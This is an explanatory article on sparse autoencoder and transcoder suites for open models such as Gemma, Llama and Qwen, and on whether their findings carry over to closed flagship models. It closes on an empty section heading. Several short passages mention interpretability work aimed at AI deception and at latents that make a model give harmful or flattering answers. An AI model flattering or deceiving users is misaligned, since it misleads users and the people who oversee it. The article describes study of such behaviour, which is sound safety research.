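# Sparse autoencoder and transcoder suites for open models, and whether their findings transfer to closed flagships

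## What are sparse autoencoders and transcoders, and what would it mean for a finding to transfer?

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are small neural networks that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. Each learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and represents the model's activity at a given moment as a combination of a few entries. Many entries have a meaning that a person can name, such as idioms or fraudulent emails, so dictionaries have become a main tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

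Training dictionaries for a whole model is expensive, so a few developers and independent groups do it once and publish the resulting collection, called a suite. The suites cover open-weight models, which anyone can download. Some of the same developers run larger models whose weights and dictionaries they keep private. Whether findings from a suite hold for those larger models depends on what a dictionary is and on the kind of transfer in question.

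### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes each layer as two additions to the vector. An attention sublayer gathers information from earlier tokens and adds its output, then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, which works on each token separately, adds its own. The running total is called the residual stream, and every later layer reads from it. An activation is the vector at any one of these points for a given token.

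Interpreting an activation one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A feature here is a concept or property that the model itself represents. A space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, in which one active feature looks like faint activity in others. Interference stays low when features are sparse, meaning rarely active. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) gives the example of a model that uses the concept of relativity in an answer about Einstein and the concept of eggs in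 one about omelettes, but seldom uses both at once.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect in tiny networks that had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) still considered it unsettled whether the hypothesis is true or merely useful.

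### How a sparse autoencoder works

If an activation is the sum of a few directions out of many, one can try to run the sum backwards. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this in two steps, which Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, set out for their suite of SAEs on Google DeepMind's open Gemma 2 models. An encoder turns the activation x, with n numbers, into a sparse code f with a much larger number of entries. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the code:

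f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

E and D are matrices, b and c are constant offsets, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. The columns of D are the directions of the dictionary. One learned entry, with its direction and its activation on a given text, is a latent. In Gemma Scope, σ compares each score with a threshold learned for that latent, keeps the score if it is higher and otherwise replaces it with zero. Training leaves the language model untouched and adjusts only the autoencoder, so as to minimise

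‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in f).

The first term penalizes bad reconstructions, the second penalizes the use of many latents, and λ sets the balance between them. Nobody specifies which concepts to look for. Later suites refine this recipe but still build on these two terms.

A dictionary small enough to check by hand has three directions in two dimensions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let the encoder use the same three directions, set the offsets to zero, and give every latent a threshold of 1.8. For the activation (1.2, 1.6), each encoder score is the dot product of the activation with one direction:

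- (1, 0) scores 1.2
- (0, 1) scores 1.6
- (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.0

Only the third score passes the threshold, so the code is (0, 0, 2.0). The decoder returns 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which is the original activation. Without a threshold, all three latents would fire and the sum would be (2.4, 3.2), twice the original activation. The first two latents could also reconstruct the activation by themselves, as 1.2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1), but the penalty term is higher for that solution because it uses two latents where one is enough.

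### Measuring a dictionary

Researchers report three numbers for almost every dictionary. Adding a second token to the example, with the activation (0.4, 0), illustrates the first two. Its scores are 0.4, 0 and 0.24, so nothing fires and the decoder returns (0, 0).

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. If one latent is active on the first of two tokens and none on the second, L0 is 0.5. Real values are higher. For its experiments on Gemma 2 2B, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used the Gemma Scope dictionaries that had about 16,000 latents and an L0 closest to 100, so roughly 0.6% of the latents are active on an average token.

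The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the dictionary's mean squared error divided by the mean squared error of always guessing the average activation. The dictionary's squared errors here are 0 and 0.16, with a mean of 0.08. The average activation is (0.8, 0.8), and guessing it gives a squared error of 0.8 on each token. The FVU is therefore 0.08 / 0.8 = 0.1, where 0 would be perfect.

FVU treats all errors of the same size alike, whether or not they affect the model's predictions. The third measure, the added loss, measures that effect. Researchers replace the true activation with the reconstruction, let the model finish its computation, and record how much worse it predicts the next token. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on GPT-4 in which inserting a dictionary of 16 million latents raised the loss to that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

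### Latents are not features

Much of the older literature uses "feature" both for an entry in the dictionary and for the concept in the model. Lieberum and colleagues call the entry a "latent" and reserve "feature" for the concept, a distinction that is essential for questions of transfer. Training the dictionary produces latents, which anyone with the dictionary can look up. Features are what the model is supposed to contain, and a given latent may or may not capture one.

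Suppose that, in the worked example, the model stores two separate features along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both are present. The dictionary would still use one latent, along (0.6, 0.8), and rebuild the activation perfectly, so none of the three measures would reveal the mistake. Latents also depend on the training text. Sharkey and colleagues note that SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lack good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text have them.

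Features are hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered calling any function of the input a feature, or any property that humans understand, but found problems with both definitions. They settled loosely on properties to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. That definition assumes that features recur across networks, but whether they do is much of what people asking about transfer want to find out.

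To label a latent, a person or a language model reads the passages on which it is most active and names what they have in common. One latent in Google DeepMind's announcement responds to "hot cakes" and "hit the nail on the head", and apparently concerns idioms. Steering means adding a latent's direction to the model's activations, or removing it, to change the output. In Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which announced the suite for the Gemma 3 models, turning up a set of pirate latents changes the model's reply from a stock statement that it has no personal preferences to one about plundering for treasure.

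### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP sublayer's output from that sublayer's input, so the error term in its training becomes ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖². Unlike an SAE, which describes what is present at one point in the model, it describes a step of the computation.

Dunefsky and colleagues use an example about surnames to explain why this helps. Suppose that a latent after an MLP fires on some text, and an experiment shows that an earlier latent for Polish surnames caused it. With SAEs alone, the result holds only for that text. English surnames might have the same effect, but checking requires running more texts, because a great many neurons lie between the two latents. Transcoders replace those neurons. The direct effect of an earlier latent on a later one is then the earlier latent's activation times the dot product of its decoder direction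 with the later latent's encoder direction. If the earlier latent has activation 2.0 and decoder direction (0.6, 0.8), and the later one has encoder direction (0, 1), the effect is 2.0 × 0.8 = 1.6, where the 0.8 is the same for every text.

Researchers trace such links to look for circuits, sets of features whose causal connections together produce a behaviour. Transcoder latents seem to be about as readable as SAE latents. In a blind comparison on the small model Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 random transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents, though 50 is a small sample.

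### Open siblings and flagships

Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models and keeps those of Gemini private. Gemma is an open sibling, meaning an open-weight model whose developer also runs a larger closed model built with related methods. A flagship is a developer's strongest deployed model with private weights. Google's current flagship is Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google calls "our strongest model" in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available for developers* (2026).

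Google's open Gemma models are related to its closed Gemini models. *Gemma* (2024), the report on the first generation, describes architectures, data and training recipes inspired by Gemini. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google designed Gemma 3 together with its frontier Gemini models and gave it Gemini 2.0's tokenizer. The report also says Google trained Gemma 3 by distillation, in which a model learns to match the output probabilities of a teacher model. Google's *Gemma 4* describes the newest open generation as built from the same research and technology as Gemini 3.

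The Gemma and Gemini families are easy to confuse, but their weights are still different. InfoQ's *Google Releases Gemma Scope 2 to Deepen Understanding of LLM Behavior* (2026) described Gemma Scope 2 as a set of tools for interpreting Gemini 3 models, but the suite covers only Gemma 3, in sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

Even within the Gemma family, an ordinary SAE is trained for one location in one layer of one model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used 26 SAEs with a total of 425,984 latents, one SAE per layer, to cover the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. When Gemma 3 replaced Gemma 2, Google DeepMind trained a new suite, and Google's *Gemma Scope* page still directs Gemma 2 users to the old one.

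The reason is that a dictionary depends on its model's coordinates. Elhage and colleagues observe that applying a linear transformation to a model's internal vectors, then undoing it in the weights that follow, gives an identical model with completely different axes. If the axes in the two-dimensional example turn by a right angle, the activation (1.2, 1.6) becomes (−1.6, 1.2). The old dictionary now gives scores of −1.6, 1.2 and 0. None is high enough to fire, so the reconstruction is zero. Both versions of the model produce the same output for every text, and anything true of one version's features is true of the other's, but the dictionary is useless on the second version until someone rotates it to match. Gemma and Gemini differ by far more than a rotation, so the release of a dictionary for Gemma 3 is not, by itself, evidence about Gemini.

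### Three senses of transfer

Dictionary transfer means applying a dictionary trained on one model to another, either directly or through a fitted map such as the rotation above. It succeeds if FVU and added loss on the second model are close to those of a dictionary trained on that model, and if the labels still fit. Lieberum and colleagues tested an easy case by applying SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B to the chat version, which comes from further training of the same weights. The added loss was almost as small as with SAEs trained on the chat version. FVU compared less favorably, perhaps because chat training adds some new features that matter little for predicting the next token. For a flagship, the same test requires activations that only the developer can record.

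A finding transfers when something researchers have established about a feature or circuit in one model is also true of another, whatever dictionary or other method they use to check it. The strongest confirmation comes from an intervention, in which researchers suppress the feature in the second model and see whether its behaviour changes as the first model's results predict. Matching outputs are much weaker evidence, since two models can both add correctly using different algorithms. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), for example, ask in *Gemma Scope 2* whether Gemma 3 4B adds numbers by an algorithm like the one Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model. The significance of a transfer depends on the claim. It is unsurprising that two models both represent scam emails, but it would be a substantial result if they shared a step-by-step algorithm for addition.

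Method transfer requires less of the second model. A technique developed on one model only has to work on another, by the same standard, when researchers apply it with new dictionaries and new labels. For example, McDougall and colleagues took a method from closed models to an open one by applying Anthropic's circuit-tracing procedure to Gemma 3 1B. The procedure produces attribution graphs, which map how latents influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. Anthropic had reported that cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can contribute to the MLP outputs of several layers, gave sparser graphs than transcoders confined to one layer each. McDougall and colleagues found the same in Gemma. This is good evidence that the procedure works outside Anthropic's models, but it leaves open whether the circuits match, because two equally sparse graphs can show entirely different computations.

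## Which suites have been released, and for which models?

Google DeepMind and Alibaba, which both run closed flagships, have each published dictionaries for a recent family of their own open models. OpenAI has published dictionaries for the 2019 model GPT-2 small, but apparently none for its open-weight gpt-oss models. Outsiders trained the main dictionaries for Llama and gpt-oss.

The table lists only the main releases up to April 2026. Neuronpedia, an open-source platform that hosts dictionaries from many groups, listed more than 30 releases in October 2026. "Base" means a model straight from pretraining, and "chat" means a version trained further to follow instructions.

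| Released | Trainer and suite | Model | Version | Layers | Dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-2 small | Base | All 12 | SAEs on MLP activations |
| Jul 2024 | Google DeepMind, Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Base | All | SAEs on residual stream, attention and MLP outputs; transcoders for 2B only |
| | | Gemma 2 27B | Base | 3 of 46 | Residual-stream SAEs |
| | | Gemma 2 9B | Chat | 3 of 42 | Residual-stream SAEs |
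| Oct 2024 | Fudan University, Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Base | All 32 | SAEs on residual stream, attention and MLP outputs; transcoders |
| Jan 2025 | Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | Layer 19 | One SAE |
| | | Llama 3.3 70B | Chat | Layer 50 | One SAE |
| May 2025 | Anthropic Fellows, circuit tracer | Llama 3.2 1B | Base | All | Transcoders |
| Sep 2025 | Andy Arditi | gpt-oss-20b | Chat | Several of 24 | Residual-stream SAEs |
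| Dec 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | Base and chat | All | SAEs as in Gemma Scope; transcoders; some multi-layer dictionaries |
| Apr 2026 | Alibaba, Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B and 30B-A3B; Qwen3.5 2B, 9B and 35B-A3B | Base | All | Residual-stream SAEs |
| | | Qwen3.5 27B | Chat | All 64 | Residual-stream SAEs |

Who trained the dictionaries and whether the model's developer also runs a closed flagship both matter for transfer. Google and Alibaba trained suites for their own open models and also run closed flagships. OpenAI did the same for GPT-2 small, but that model is too old and too small to count as closely related to its current models. Someone outside OpenAI trained the dictionaries for its newer open model, gpt-oss-20b. When Llama Scope and Goodfire's SAEs came out, Meta was also publishing the weights of its largest Llama models, so there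 was no closed Llama for the findings to transfer to.

### Suites from the model's own developer

Lieberum and colleagues built Gemma Scope partly because earlier SAEs for modern models usually covered a single layer. Several of those SAEs were for proprietary models, which made the work harder for outsiders to build on. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions of the same SAE with different L0. The models most like a flagship have the least coverage. The chat version of the 9B model has SAEs at only three layers. The 27B model also has them at only three, which is too few to follow a computation through the whole model.

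For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs and transcoders on every layer of all five sizes of Gemma 3, then fine-tuned a copy of each for the chat versions. They also trained crosscoders on four layers of every model. A crosscoder reconstructs the activations of several layers from one shared set of latents. The suite includes cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, 270M and 1B.

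That last limit affects comparisons with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic studied with a cross-layer transcoder. Anyone who wants to check whether Gemma 3 4B adds numbers the way Haiku does has to use single-layer transcoders, which produce denser graphs, or train a cross-layer transcoder themselves.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes 14 groups of SAEs for seven models, two groups per model. Two of the seven are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. Qwen3 30B-A3B, for example, has about 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token. The models covered by Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 are all dense. Alibaba's suite is narrower in the kinds of dictionary it offers, with only residual-stream SAEs and no transcoders. It can help locate a concept in a Qwen model but offers less help in working out how an MLP sublayer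 computed it.

Of the seven Qwen models in the suite, only Qwen3.5 27B is a chat version. The other six are base models, although most people use chat models. This may not be a serious problem, since SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B worked almost as well on its chat version, but the same may not hold for Qwen. The suite includes none of Alibaba's closed models, such as Qwen3-Max, and its largest model has 35 billion parameters.

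OpenAI was early to publish sparse autoencoders. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small* (2023) lists OpenAI's first set, and Neuronpedia also hosts a later version. OpenAI's gpt-oss models would be far better than GPT-2 Small for studying whether findings transfer to closed models. According to the announcement reposted as *OpenAI releases gpt-oss*, the company trained them with techniques informed by its most advanced internal models, including o3. They are therefore related to OpenAI's closed models in the same way that Gemma is related to Google's.

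OpenAI does not seem to have released a dictionary for its gpt-oss models. Neuronpedia's *GPT-OSS-20B* page lists only Arditi's release, and the platform's October 2026 list adds no other. Neuronpedia is not a complete register, so this is not proof, but OpenAI does publish there. In February 2026 it released CircuitGPT-Python on the platform, a model specially trained for research on transformers with mostly zero weights, whose circuits are easier to read.

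### Dictionaries from outsiders

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), the most thorough independent suite, released 256 dictionaries for the base version of one mid-sized model, Llama 3.1 8B. They cover four positions in each of the model's 32 layers, in two sizes of about 32,000 and 128,000 latents. The four positions include a transcoder, according to the model card. Llama Scope therefore allows much the same work on Llama 3.1 8B as Gemma Scope does on Gemma 2 2B, including tracing circuits.

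Goodfire, an interpretability company, covered larger models but fewer layers. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* describes one single-layer SAE for each model, with an average of 121 active latents on the 70B model and 91 on the 8B model. A single layer is enough to search for a concept or steer with it, but not to see where the concept came from.

Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* later introduced two SAEs for a much larger model, DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. One was trained on activations from a general reasoning dataset and the other on activations from mathematics. Few independent researchers can run a model that large, so Goodfire also published databases of the passages on which each latent is most active. Goodfire could train the SAEs because DeepSeek had made R1's weights public, whereas a closed model would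 have required the developer's cooperation.

Anthropic's main contribution was a library that draws attribution graphs for open models. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced the library, which at first supported Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. It needs transcoders for each model, and for Gemma it uses the ones from Gemma Scope. Neuronpedia credits a separate set of circuit-tracer transcoders to Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, who wrote the library as participants in the Anthropic Fellows program. These transcoders make Anthropic's method available on other companies' models, but they are not dictionaries for Claude.

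Arditi's SAEs for gpt-oss-20b have about 131,000 latents each. The set includes layer 11 and, according to a separate Neuronpedia page, layer 3. The model has 24 layers, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss*. Neuronpedia has no dictionaries for the larger gpt-oss-120b. Anyone comparing an OpenAI flagship with an open OpenAI model therefore currently has a few residual-stream SAEs for the smaller model and no transcoders on Neuronpedia.

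### How far the suites lag behind the models

Google released Gemma Scope on 31 July 2024, about a month after the first Gemma 2 models. Gemma 3 came out in March 2025, and Gemma Scope 2 followed nine months later, on 19 December. Qwen-Scope came out about a year after Qwen3, but much sooner after Qwen3.5.

In October 2026, six months after Gemma 4 launched, Neuronpedia listed no official suite for it. The model family was out by 8 April, when Botmonster Tech published *Gemma 4 architecture explained* (2026), and Google announced another size in June in *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026). Google's *Gemma Scope* page did not mention Gemma 4 in August.

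Independent researchers were quicker. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-4-E2B* page dates the first Gemma 4 SAEs to May 2026 and credits Decode Research, which supports the platform, while the October list credits David Chanin. The set includes an SAE with about 65,000 latents at layer 21 of a small Gemma 4 model. Arditi's SAEs for gpt-oss came out about a month after the model, and McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) at Goodfire offered an interpreted Llama 3.3 70B through a paid interface within weeks of that model's release. These faster releases cover less, since all of the sets are small compared with Gemma Scope 2.

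Because of the delay, Google's newest official dictionaries are for Gemma 3, a relative of a flagship at least two generations old. Gemma 3 shares a tokenizer with Gemini 2.0, while the current flagship is a Gemini 4 model. A difference between Gemma 3 and today's Gemini could therefore come from age as easily as from size.

Google's documentation doesn't explain why there is no Gemma 4 suite, but changing research priorities may be the reason. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the Google DeepMind team wrote that it had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs" but hoped the suite would still be useful. Some researchers now doubt the premise of the approach. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the unreadable neurons in an early and influential image model, and that researchers can study neurons directly without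 training a dictionary. Cammarata also studied language models, and writes that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata calls this view a working hypothesis. The essay comes from Goodfire, which trained some of the largest public SAEs.

### What is public about the dictionaries of closed models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published papers about dictionaries they trained on closed models, but they have not released the weights of the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Haiku.

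For GPT-4, OpenAI released a paper, code and a website for browsing latents. Willison reports in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* that the website offered only 65,536 of the 16 million latents, or about 0.4%, and showed their activity on the Pile, a public text collection, instead of OpenAI's internal training data. Visitors could judge whether a label fitted the examples, but they could not try new sentences or look up most of the latents.

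Anthropic published a paper and a similar browser for Claude 3 Sonnet, but some basic facts about the dictionaries for closed models are secret. The Llama Scope paper (He et al.) compares its dictionaries with those for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. It gives the number of latents in each, but lists the ratio of latents to activation vector length as "Proprietary" for the two closed models. With both figures, readers could calculate how wide those models are.

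Anthropic published attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku on selected prompts, and readers can explore them online. It later released code to make new graphs, but only for open models. With Gemma Scope 2, anyone can download the model and its dictionaries and run them on any text, whereas outsiders see only the examples that the developer selected for the closed models. InfoQ's report that Anthropic and OpenAI had released their own "AI microscopes", as Google had, is therefore misleading.

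OpenAI continues to use SAEs that it has not released. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) looked for latents that cause a model to give harmful or flattering answers, typically using an SAE with 2 million latents. The post describes the method in enough detail for others to apply it to an open model, but outsiders cannot check the individual latents because the SAE was not released with it.

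Anthropic has likewise published trained versions of a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, only for open models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description. They used the tool on three Claude models, including in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

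### What the developers say their suites are for

In their announcements, neither Google nor Alibaba claims that findings from its suite hold for its flagship.

Google presents its suites as tools for outside researchers. When it announced Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues hoped to make Gemma 2 the best model family for open interpretability research and to help the field protect against hallucinations and deception. The Gemma Scope 2 announcement adds goals such as auditing AI agents and comparing a model's stated reasoning with its internal state. McDougall and colleagues come closest to a claim about another model when they cite C2S Scale, a 27B model that helped find a possible route to a cancer therapy, as an example of the sort of behaviour their tools might help explain. They add that they did not train Gemma Scope 2 on that model, and they do not mention Gemini. InfoQ's article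 mistakenly names Gemini 3 in its opening but correctly names Gemma 3 further down.

Alibaba Cloud has a more practical aim for Qwen-Scope, which it presents as a toolkit for analysing and developing Qwen models. *Qwen-Scope* gives examples from several stages of development. In one, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the latents by how strongly they fired on the faulty answer, found one for Chinese text and suppressed it, which removed the Chinese from the answer. Another example concerns endless repetition, which happens too rarely for reinforcement learning to correct efficiently. The team amplified the latents linked to repetition to produce more of these answers, then used them in training as examples of what to avoid. The team also compares the latents that different benchmarks activate, to find benchmarks that largely measure the same thing.

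All of these uses would be valuable on a closed flagship too. Alibaba could train new dictionaries on Qwen3-Max and repeat the procedure, so it would not need any finding about Qwen3 8B to hold for Qwen3-Max. That would be method transfer, and outsiders could not tell whether Alibaba had done it.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in its methods transferring to other models. It uses its Llama SAEs in a paid interface for steering models, and in its announcement it invites companies to ask about applying similar techniques to their own models. Anthropic says it released the circuit tracer because understanding of AI systems lags far behind their capabilities and because more people should be able to work on the problem. The tracer's first examples cover multi-step reasoning and multilingual representations in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, two subjects that Anthropic had also studied in Claude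 3.5 Haiku.

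## How are the suites built, and what do they cost?

Two dictionaries for the same model can differ just because their makers trained them differently. Anyone comparing a dictionary for an open model with one for a closed model therefore needs to know how each dictionary was trained, or they may mistake a difference in dictionary training for a difference between the models. Gemma Scope 2 uses an elaborate training method, and Qwen-Scope uses a much simpler one.

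### Sites and sizes in Gemma Scope 2

McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs at three sites in every layer of Gemma 3:

- the outputs of the attention heads, joined into one vector, before the sublayer's final matrix mixes them
- the output of the MLP sublayer, after normalization
- the residual stream, after the MLP has added its output

At every layer, users can choose either about 16,000 or 256,000 latents and a target L0 of either 10 or 100. Each layer has 12 SAEs and eight transcoders, four with an extra "skip" connection and four without. The 27B model has 62 layers, so there are 1,240 dictionaries for the base version and another 1,240 for the chat version.

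Four layers of each model, at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth, have a wider choice of dictionaries, with up to a million latents on the residual stream. The model card from McDougall and colleagues recommends 64,000 or 256,000 latents and an L0 of 30 to 60 for most tasks. Dictionaries in that L0 range exist only at these four layers, so someone tracing a circuit through the whole model has to use an L0 of 10 or 100.

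For one combination of width and L0 at these layers, the suite also includes copies trained from different random initializations. These provide a baseline for transfer, because if two dictionaries for the same layer share only some of their latents, there is no reason to expect dictionaries for two different models to share more.

### The JumpReLU threshold

Early SAEs used a ReLU, a function that replaces negative scores with zero and leaves positive ones alone. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains that a latent often scores slightly above zero when its concept is absent, and a ReLU lets these false positives through. Lowering every score by a constant removes them but also shrinks the genuine ones.

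The worked example from the first section had scores of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. Subtracting 1.8 from each correctly leaves only the third latent active, but its activation is 0.2 instead of 2.0, so the reconstruction is a tenth of the correct size. JumpReLU, the threshold function in both Gemma suites, discards the first two scores and leaves the 2.0 unchanged.

Thresholds are hard to train because a tiny change in one usually has no effect on a given token, which leaves the training algorithm no slope to follow. But across many tokens, a few scores always lie close to the threshold, so the average loss does change smoothly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate its slope from the scores in a narrow window around the threshold. The threshold rises if switching on a latent there reduces the squared error by less than λ, the penalty for one more active latent, and falls if it reduces the error by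 more.

This method also let them penalize the number of active latents directly. Earlier SAEs penalized the sum of the activations, which is easier to train but makes every activation too small.

### Aiming for a chosen L0

With a penalty of λ times the number of active latents, trainers choose λ and find out afterwards what L0 it produces. For the first Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs with many values of λ to get a range of sparsities. Gemma Scope 2 sets a target instead. If n is the number of latents active on a token and T is the target, training minimizes

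‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (2/T) × (n − T)².

With a target of 50, a token with either 40 or 60 active latents incurs a penalty of λ × 0.04 × 100 = 4λ, and a token with exactly 50 incurs none. Users can therefore compare two layers, or two sizes of Gemma, at about the same L0.

McDougall and colleagues write that the factor 2/T makes this penalty about as steep as the linear one when n is twice the target. But the formula's slope at that point is 4λ, compared with λ for the linear penalty, so a factor of 1/(2T) would fit their description better. Anyone reimplementing the method should check which factor the code uses, although the target is the same either way.

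### Latents that fire too often

JumpReLU and Top-k SAEs tend to learn a few latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, and these are usually hard to interpret. In dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06% were this frequent, which is at most 78 latents. If 78 latents each fired on a tenth of all tokens, they would still account for about eight of the active latents on an average token. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in an update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, warn that the usual interpretability score can mislead because it averages over randomly chosen latents. Few of those are the frequent ones, so they have little effect on it.

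McDougall and colleagues added a second penalty on latents that fire often. An aggressive version of it eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

This may have a drawback. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, reports that most high-frequency latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions and never fire together. Training again from a different random start gives different individual latents, but they span the same space, which suggests they reflect something real in the model. If so, Gemma Scope 2 has to describe it with other latents or leave it out, and not finding it in the suite would be weak evidence that Gemma lacks it.

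### Matryoshka training

SAE training penalizes every active latent, so it favours one specific latent over a general and a specific one together. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) show this in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, using a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fired on female words in general, including the name "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent and the general latent no longer fired on that name, an effect called feature absorption. In feature splitting, a related problem, several narrow latents replace a general one entirely.

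Both problems get worse as dictionaries grow. They also make labels unreliable across models, because a latent labelled "female words" may miss different words in each dictionary.

Matryoshka training, named after the Russian nesting dolls, requires the first part of the dictionary to work without the rest. If x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from only the first m latents, training minimizes the sum

‖x − x̂ₘ₁‖² + ‖x − x̂ₘ₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₘₙ‖²

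for a series of increasing sizes. Bussmann and colleagues used 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 have to reconstruct every activation as well as they can by themselves, so they tend to learn broad concepts. They cannot leave "Lily" to a latent further down the list, because that latent is missing from the smallest reconstruction.

Bussmann and colleagues tested the method on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, against SAEs of the same size with an L0 of 40. They counted how often latents that detect a word's first letter failed to fire because a more specific latent fired instead.

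| | Matryoshka | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Training took about 50% longer. Absorption improved a lot for a small loss of accuracy, although first letters are an unusually tidy test case. The SAEs in this test also used BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents per batch of tokens, rather than JumpReLU.

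In announcing Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues say that Matryoshka training helps SAEs find more useful concepts and fixes some flaws in the first suite. Their technical paper is more cautious and lists as an open problem whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting. It does report that latents early in the list fire more often than later ones, as expected if the early ones are more general.

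### Dictionaries for the chat models

To make dictionaries for the chat models, McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned the base dictionaries on conversations. The user prompts came from the public datasets OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the corresponding Gemma 3 chat model wrote the replies. The activations therefore come from text that the model would produce.

For the first Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues put Gemma's chat markers around ordinary pretraining documents. The model processed each document as if it were part of a conversation, even though the text didn't read like one. Smith and colleagues later tried several ways of training chat SAEs and found that all did about equally well. They recommend fine-tuning an SAE trained on pretraining data with a little chat data, which is close to the method used for Gemma Scope 2.

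Starting from the base dictionary takes less compute than training from scratch, and it makes the base and chat dictionaries easier to compare, since each chat latent began as a particular base latent. It works because base-model dictionaries already fit chat models fairly well. The method helps with a flagship only if a dictionary for a closely related base model already exists.

### Skip transcoders

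Part of what an MLP does is close to linear, meaning that it passes information along after rotating or rescaling it. An ordinary transcoder has to spend latents on this part. A skip transcoder handles it with a separate matrix that connects the input directly to the output:

ŷ = Df + c + Sx

The first two terms are the same decoder as in an SAE, and S is the skip matrix, which has no sparsity penalty. If the dictionary has 16 latents for every dimension of the activation, S adds only about 3% more weights.

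*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) introduced the skip transcoder. Replacing an MLP in Gemma 2 2B with a skip transcoder raised the model's loss by 0.53%, compared with 1.6% for an SAE on the MLP's output. Explanations of the skip transcoder's latents were also somewhat more accurate. The gain over ordinary transcoders was clear on the small model Pythia-160M, where the loss rose by 0.73% with the skip connection and 1.23% without it. Paulo and colleagues expected skip transcoders to be better for finding circuits too, but had not tested this.

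### Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders

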